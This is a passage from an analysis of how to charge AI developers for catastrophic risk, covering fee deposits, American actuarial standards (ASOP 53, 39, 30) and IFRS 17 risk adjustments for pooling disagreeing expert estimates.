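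Trout's single fee for each training run doesn't suit this rule, since the danger from a model lasts as long as people use it or can steal it. Developers could pay part of the fee before training and the rest in instalments afterwards. A load for haste could work as a deposit that the government returns if later evidence shows the run was safe. The deposit would have to be larger than the intended charge. If the developer expects to lose it only when the 10% expert is right, an average charge of $120 million requires a deposit of $600 million.

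### Actuarial and accounting standards

This procedure mostly fits the Actuarial Standards of Practice (ASOPs), the professional rules that American actuaries follow. ASOP 53, which covers estimates of future insurance costs, requires actuaries to disclose what their estimate is meant to measure, such as a mean or a mean plus a margin for risk. An agency that published $10 million without explaining that it was a median would not meet this requirement. ASOP 39, which covers catastrophe losses, requires actuaries to consider whether the historical record represents the risk, and they may use models or other data if it doesn't. For AI catastrophes, that would usually mean relying on the panel and on estimates of what particular scenarios would cost.

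ASOP 30, the standard most relevant to the load, covers profit, the cost of capital, and contingency provisions. A contingency provision is an amount added to a price when average actual costs are expected to differ from estimated costs. An actuary should add one only if no other change to the calculation would close that gap, and it isn't meant as a charge for year-to-year variation in results. Suppose the agency pools the estimates with the geometric mean and gets $10 million, but believes that average claims will be $222 million. It could add a contingency provision of $212 million, but under ASOP 30 it should correct the pooling method first. Once it uses the arithmetic mean, disagreement among the estimates is not by itself a reason to add a contingency provision.

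The international accounting standard for insurance, IFRS 17, seems to support the opposite conclusion. Insurers that use it add a risk adjustment to the liabilities in their accounts. The adjustment should be higher when they know less about the estimate and its trend, and when losses are rare and severe. It should fall as experience reduces the uncertainty. A private insurer that covered the panel's risk should therefore report a larger adjustment than it would if the experts all agreed on 2.22%.

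But the adjustment is the compensation that the insurer itself requires for bearing uncertainty, so it reflects the insurer's attitude to ambiguity but doesn't show that the attitude is justified. The standard doesn't prescribe a formula, and a government that can spread a $10 billion claim over 160 million people may require almost no compensation. Insurers must also disclose the confidence level that their adjustment corresponds to, but this disclosure is not much help with a single all-or-nothing claim. With a 2.22% chance of a loss, an insurer that wanted to be 95% sure of having enough would set aside nothing, and one that wanted to be 98% sure would set aside the full $10 billion.
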